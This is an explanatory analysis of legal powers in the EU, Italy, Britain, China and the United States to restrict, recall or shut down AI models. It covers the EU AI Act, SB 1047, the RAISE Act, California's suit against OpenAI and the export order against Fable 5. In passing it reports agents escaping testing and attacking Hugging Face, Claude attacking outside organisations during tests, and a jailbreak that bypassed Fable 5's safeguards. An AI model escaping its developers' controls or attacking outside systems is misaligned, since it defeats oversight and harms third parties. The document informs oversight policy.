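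Suppose a provider has an annual worldwide turnover of €40 billion, of which €8 billion comes from the EU. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If the model accounts for all the provider's EU sales, obeying a Commission request to withdraw it for six months would cost €4 billion in revenue. Refusing could be cheaper, unless the Commission can keep adding fines. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" among the factors the Commission must consider in setting an amount, but it gives no rate for them and does not expressly allow them. The provider would also have to consider its reputation and its other dealings with the Commission.

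Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the EU treaties, a provider also has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests a measure. Because the dialogue is optional, a provider cannot delay an urgent request by insisting on one. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which lets a company settle a case without a finding that it broke the rules. A provider might, for example, commit to keeping a stricter cybersecurity classifier in place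 until outside testers had examined a better one. If it broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen proceedings.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act. The Commission still cannot use these measures against a model that turns out to be dangerous even though its provider has followed every rule.

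This route may be open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that stopping a model goes beyond procedure. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a reason for a fine, although the Commission could fine the provider for the underlying breach.

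### Recalling a model that runs on remote servers

Article 3 of the EU AI Act distinguishes between withdrawal and recall, as with ordinary consumer products. Withdrawal prevents an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling its use.

Both definitions cover "AI systems", such as a finished chatbot, and the Act has no separate versions for models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, an annotated copy of the law, shows that amendments made in July 2026 left both definitions unchanged. It seems natural to apply them to models too, but no court has yet had to decide how.

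Customers of a remotely served model have no copy to return, so a recall would have to work by disabling use, meaning the provider would stop answering requests from the EU. A withdrawal might only stop the provider from accepting new EU customers. But the Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model "for distribution or use", and a provider arguably supplies the model each time it answers a request. On that reading, a withdrawal would also cut off existing customers. The Commission would therefore need to specify who loses access, rather than simply order a "recall" or "withdrawal".

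Neither measure requires the provider to delete the weights, and both apply only to the EU market. A provider could recall a model in Europe but still serve American customers and use the model internally, so even the EU's widest measure falls short of a full shutdown. In some cases it would be unclear whether the measures apply, for instance if the travel company with the booking assistant were Canadian and its European travellers' requests reached the developer under a Canadian customer's key.

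Article 93 requests also go only to providers, so the Commission could not use one to make a cloud company stop running another company's model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice, and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Models released before 2 August 2025 are mostly exempt for now. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

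The AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

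The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations, all during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

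In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up on these requests by using the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market.

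The Commission had not announced any Article 93 measure by 6 December 2026, 15 weeks after its first formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

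It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and lawyers have contested the Act's reach on this point, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc mentions a way around the exemption, which is to treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Even if that argument succeeds, Article 93's strongest measures are poorly suited to this kind of harm, because taking a released model off the European market would not stop its developer from testing the next one.

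Limited staff may also slow the Commission down. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The report is by Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the open letter. Requests for information take less work than evaluations, which may be one reason the Commission started with them.

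### National authorities and high-risk systems

National authorities have separate powers over high-risk AI systems, meaning those with sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. If a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, an authority can order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider does not act, the authority can ban the system in its own territory. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

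Most of the requirements for these systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

These powers could stop one product without affecting the underlying model. If an authority found a recruitment tool discriminatory, it could have the tool withdrawn while the model remained available for other uses. The AI Office may still be responsible for some products. Before the Omnibus was final, Christoph noted that it would give the office sole supervision of systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider had also developed the underlying model.

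The Omnibus also added a ban that would cover tools like the one Grok's users exploited in January 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits supplying systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not intended for this, the ban applies only where such images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A developer can therefore comply by adding an effective filter instead of withdrawing its image generator.

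### Italy's data protection orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped a chatbot more than three years before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets national authorities warn or reprimand a company, order it to change how it handles personal data, or temporarily or permanently ban it from processing that data. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what its users type, so banning a company from processing Italian users' data in effect bans it from serving them.

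On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT had also recently leaked some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

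On 11 April the Garante offered to lift its ban if OpenAI took several steps by the end of the month, including publishing clearer privacy information, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and asking users' ages. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it had gone offline. OpenAI did not have to retrain or delete the model.

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek in January 2025, issuing its order two days after asking the company for information. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, an answer the authority considered wholly inadequate. OpenAI had cooperated because it wanted to return to the Italian market. When a company rejects the authority's jurisdiction, a ban on processing does not by itself block access to the service.

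A company can challenge such an order in an Italian civil court within 30 days, or 60 if it is based abroad. The order remains in force unless the court suspends it.

Italy could act alone because neither company had a main establishment in the EU at the time. When a company has one, the authority in that country normally takes the lead. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data in February 2024, so Ireland's authority would now usually handle a case about ChatGPT. The Garante could still impose urgent measures in Italy, but for at most three months.

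Data protection orders work quickly, but an authority can issue one only over a data protection problem. If a model gave good instructions for making a pathogen but its developer handled personal data properly, the Garante would have no grounds to stop the model.

### Court orders under Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from other harmful material. Ofcom normally investigates, sends the company a provisional decision and considers its reply before making a final decision, a process that usually takes months. It can then order specific fixes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court.

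If the breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court for two kinds of order against other companies. A service restriction order makes firms such as payment processors, advertisers and search engines stop supporting the service. If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm, an access restriction order can make internet providers and app stores block it. The court decides whether either order is justified and has to consider the order's effect on other people's rights. Ofcom can apply for an interim version of either order before it has proved a breach, if a breach is likely and the potential harm is too serious to wait.

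Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok's images on 12 January 2026. Two days later, before Ofcom had gone to court, X announced its wider limits on image editing. X was also under pressure from other governments and from Apple.

The Act covers social networks more fully than AI models. As passed in 2023, it covered services where users can share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It covered Grok on X because users' posts and Grok's images appear on a social network. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time and does not search the web could fall outside the Act, whatever it wrote. In February 2026 the British government said it would close this gap for illegal content.

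### China's powers over generative AI

China's main rules on chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Any service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch, so the authorities can often keep a model off the market rather than remove it later.

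The rules also require providers to take graduated measures themselves. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from producing it, remove any that already exists, correct the fault by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user, limit functions, or suspend or end the user's access. In China, "illegal content" includes political speech that would be lawful in Europe, so these measures serve censorship as well as safety.

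If the provider itself breaks the rules, Chinese regulators can issue a warning, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Wider laws on cybersecurity and data allow them to close websites and revoke business licences. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, can have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. In practice, this means blocking them.

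Chinese regulators use these powers on a large scale. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse that began that April. The figure combines products that regulators removed with those they made developers repair, and many were probably small apps built on other companies' models.

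A company can apply for an administrative review of a penalty within 60 days or sue within six months, but the penalty normally stays in force during the challenge. If the Cyberspace Administration itself imposed the penalty, it also conducts the review. The company can still go to court afterwards, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a successful challenge to a national regulator is unlikely.

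## What American authorities can order

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by September 2026, when OpenAI was still asking for one. Federal officials can use export controls, as they did against Fable 5 in June. Otherwise, an American authority usually needs the developer's agreement or a court order to restrict a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to switch them off, but it did not become law.

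### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) initially covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, its training, and all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controlled.

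Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified after training. A very heavily fine-tuned copy counted as a new model with its own developer. Because the definition covered only what the developer controlled, it left out copies that other people had downloaded or stolen. The bill did not define control, so it was unclear whether Anthropic, for example, would control the Claude models that Amazon runs on Bedrock.

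A separate clause would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run a model, if the customer had enough computing power to train a covered model. The clause did not specify who could order a shutdown.

The bill required a developer shutting down a model to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but didn't explain what to do about that risk. If the developer left one copy running for hospitals that depended on it, for example, it would not have carried out a full shutdown, because the definition covered every copy under its control. It could have warned the hospitals first or delayed the shutdown while they switched to a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues recommend letting critical customers keep their access while everyone else loses it, but the clause did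 not provide for this.

The bill's shutdown clause included no milder step, but other parts of the bill allowed for one. Developers had to take reasonable care to use "appropriate safeguards", which could have included classifiers or limits on users. They could train and evaluate a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, but could not offer it to the public. This ban was closer to a withdrawal than to a full shutdown.

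No official could have ordered a shutdown directly. Each developer had to describe in advance when it would shut its model down, and the state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. The court could then issue an injunction, ordering the developer to do something or stop doing it, or grant any other relief it thought appropriate. A judge could therefore have chosen a partial restriction, and the developer could have appealed. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.

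Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), its main requirements are that the most advanced developers publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two laws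 require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Developer must be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
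| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Attorney general can seek an injunction under the law itself | Yes | No | No |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official slow, restrict or stop a running model. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down in a critical incident, which a California State Assembly analysis called "a disclosure requirement only". The RAISE Act's list of topics that a framework must cover omits even this disclosure, and so does California's list if Morrison Foerster's comparison is right. New York also dropped a stronger provision, passed by its legislature in 2025, that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

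Incident reports can alert officials to a danger, but many incidents don't meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, as far as is publicly known. If the Act had been in force, OpenAI might have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

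Both laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. A developer whose framework, like NVIDIA's, provides for reduced access when it detects misuse would risk a fine if it detected misuse and did nothing, but the fine itself would not reduce anyone's access. New York's rules for large developers apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine could cost them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The threat of fines may also discourage developers from promising specific restrictions.

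New York's RAISE Act contains one ban on operating a model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts, and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the Act doesn't let the regulator reject a statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous. If a developer fails to file, the regulator can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. The attorney general might be able to stop the developer through an older New York law that allows injunctions against businesses that repeatedly act illegally, because the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place.

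### Settlements and lawsuits under older laws

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, including those that involve AI. Most of its cases end in a settlement, in which the company accepts an order and can be fined for breaking it. These orders can be narrow. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing service included a tool for generating customer reviews. The order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews but did not restrict the rest of its product. The Rite Aid settlement, besides requiring deletion, banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

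An order that depends on an agency's policy can also disappear when the policy changes. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set aside the Rytr order, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation.

If a company refuses to settle, the FTC can hold an administrative trial and order it to stop a practice. The company can then appeal to a federal court. In urgent cases the agency can ask a court for a temporary injunction while its own case continues, but it would still need to show that the practice was probably unlawful. A practice is unfair, and therefore unlawful, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could argue that offering a model with dangerous biological knowledge meets this test, but the victims of an attack might not be the developer's customers,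 and the argument is largely untested.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer-protection laws. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida is also asking the court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. If that data included what children type, OpenAI would have to exclude those children from ChatGPT until their parents agreed, but adults would keep their access.

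Private plaintiffs can ask for urgent orders too. In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for a temporary restraining order against OpenAI (Edelson PC, *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). A judge can grant such an order within days, before a full hearing. In what appears to be the same case, a stalker allegedly used ChatGPT to write long, official-looking documents about the plaintiff and sent them to her family and clients. After she sued, OpenAI said it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. So a lawsuit can prompt a developer to ban an account, one of the narrowest restrictions available, without a final judgment.

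Orders that control what a model writes may be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, declined to hold that they do. Until higher courts rule, an order requiring age checks or better monitoring would probably be easier to defend than a ban on discussing a subject.

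### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

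Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) lists four remedies:

- an injunction, to make OpenAI change its practices;
- abatement, an order to remove what the state considers a public nuisance;
- disgorgement, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations;
- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

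Abatement can involve more than stopping an activity. In an earlier California case, the court ordered three paint manufacturers to pay for removing lead paint hazards from homes.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint names two OpenAI entities as defendants, and each could owe up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If the court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the complaint alleges the agents took against Hugging Face, the maximum would be about $88 million. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person who received a misleading statement, which could produce a much larger sum for a company as widely used as OpenAI.

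None of the four remedies would necessarily take a model away from the public. The agents ran on experimental models, and the state objects mainly to how OpenAI tested them. A judge could order stronger isolation, continuous monitoring or a halt to certain tests while ChatGPT stayed online. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that the older laws allow an injunction and SB 53 does not.

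Using those laws has taken time. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, nearly four months before California sued. On 25 September the company announced a pause in training its most capable models, which it ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's account of the complaint. The state served a subpoena at the end of September, but alleges that OpenAI supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages. Without details of the tests, a judge would struggle to design a restriction that stopped the dangerous ones and let the rest continue. The European Commission has an advantage because it can demand access to the model itself.

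OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those safeguards work, OpenAI could argue that the court no longer needs to order changes. California could reply that OpenAI can easily reverse voluntary changes but could be held in contempt of court if it disobeyed an injunction.

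The state could ask for a preliminary injunction before trial. A California judge would consider how likely the state was to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. When the government shows that it will probably win under a law that expressly allows injunctions, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise.

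If OpenAI appealed, the wording of the order could determine whether it applied during the appeal. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something new but not an order to stop doing something. An order to install a monitoring system might have no effect until the appeal ended, while an order to stop running unmonitored tests would remain in force. A judge who wants a partial measure to work immediately has a reason to write it as a prohibition.

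### Proposals for federal powers

A June 2026 executive order deals with testing models before release. Developers can legally decline any testing that is voluntary. An executive order can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers, but it cannot by itself give them a new power to restrict private companies' models, which would normally require Congress to pass a law.

OpenAI wants such a law, but without a power to block models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, but only for the few companies developing the most capable systems. Lehane also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but did not propose that an official be able to block or withdraw a particular model. OpenAI promised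 to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. Under that promise the company itself decides, and the public cannot appeal if it decides wrongly.

OpenAI also endorsed several California bills that had passed the legislature by September. One, SB 1119, would require age checks and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children and teenagers. It would restrict who can use a product, and how, but would not give regulators power over the underlying model. Another, SB 813, would let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks. Their findings could help a court or regulator choose a restriction, but Lehane's description of the bill does not mention a power to impose one.

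The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress would make the main decision in advance by defining what is illegal. If the definition covers models already in use, as Reason argues in its headline, their developers could face a ban without first facing milder restrictions. Companies would also find a ban written into law harder to overturn than a federal department's decision, which they can usually challenge in court and a judge can suspend during the case.

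In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Depending on its wording, such a ban could work as a restriction on use. A developer might have to prevent its models from designing their successors but could still offer them to customers for other work.

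## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours Americans had lost access too. Export controls let federal officials restrict a model faster than they could through a lawsuit or a new statute.

### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection. On Thursday night, Amazon called officials about its researchers' report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials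 that evening or the next morning.

Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

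Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

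Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could switch to a weaker model. They still had to find every place where their software used Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, because some tools adopt a developer's newest model automatically.

| Date in 2026 | Export controls | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
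|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | The public | A few vetted partners |
| 12 June | Both models, all foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Eased for Mythos 5 only | None | Selected US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Withdrawn | None until the next day | Selected US organisations |
| 1 July | None | The public | Selected US organisations, with others to follow |

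### Why the order took effect at once

American export controls apply to software and technical information as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, treats a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a French colleague, their company has exported the code to France. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents.

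A new regulation normally has to go through public notice and comment. BIS can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular export now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately, and that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters also do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

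Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used this power before, according to an export control expert in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person.

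It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer but not the weights. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

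Commerce could argue that access gives away technology because a user can train another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a difficulty with this argument, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model probably isn't a controlled release just because a user could copy the model through its answers.

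Rozenshtein also raises the argument that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This argument would support restricting particular kinds of answers better than banning all use of the model.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide whether remote access is an export. If a court ruled that it is not, BIS could still control transfers of weights but would lose this fast way of stopping a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

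### What each side showed

Lutnick wrote that he feared diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support this. The government's public case came mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that Sacks said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration issued the order reluctantly.

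Anthropic could not build a precise fix in 90 minutes; it announced its new classifier 18 days later. On the Friday afternoon, it could realistically only withdraw Fable 5, block a very broad range of requests, or leave the model as it was. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that the model should be left as it was.

Anthropic later supported this with tests showing that weaker models other than Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it compared with Fable 5 could also write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

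Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the researchers' successful requests as ordinary defensive work and argues that a model that could not help with them would be worse at repairing software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the signatures show how much defenders valued the models but are weak evidence about Amazon's findings.

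The two sides also assessed the risk differently. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what anyone could already get elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, which is a judgement about the model rather than the jailbreak. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls these the incremental-risk and capability-based approaches. He thinks the second deserves more credit than its critics give it, because a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. But almost every advanced model has some sensitive capability, so this approach could justify restricting nearly all of them.

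Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the results in Amazon's report. They don't show what a more persistent attacker could have obtained from Fable 5 with the same technique, since Fable 5 is more capable than the models in the comparison. The government has published no evidence that the technique led to anything worse.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, but Amazon's report and the government's risk assessment remain unpublished. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. No evidence for this has been published, and Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within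 Commerce, was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view accurately, the case for the order must have rested on something other than their judgment of the safeguards.

### Objections to the process

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it identifies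 an emerging technology for control. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences, but this answer doesn't explain whether the separate requirement for emerging technologies applied.

Others suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real reason for the order, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

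Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make developers less open with the government. That would be a serious problem, because officials often depend on developers and their partners to learn of a jailbreak.

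### What Anthropic would have needed to obey the order as written

Anthropic would have had to know each user's immigration status to keep Fable 5 running only for Americans, and a passport does not establish that status. A French citizen could use the model with permanent residence in the United States but not with a temporary work visa.

The identity checks some developers already use could have been extended to immigration status, but only for account holders. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products would have had to check their own users and employees and certify the results. Anthropic would also have had to separate its staff by immigration status, and might have lost the engineers it needed to repair the safeguards.

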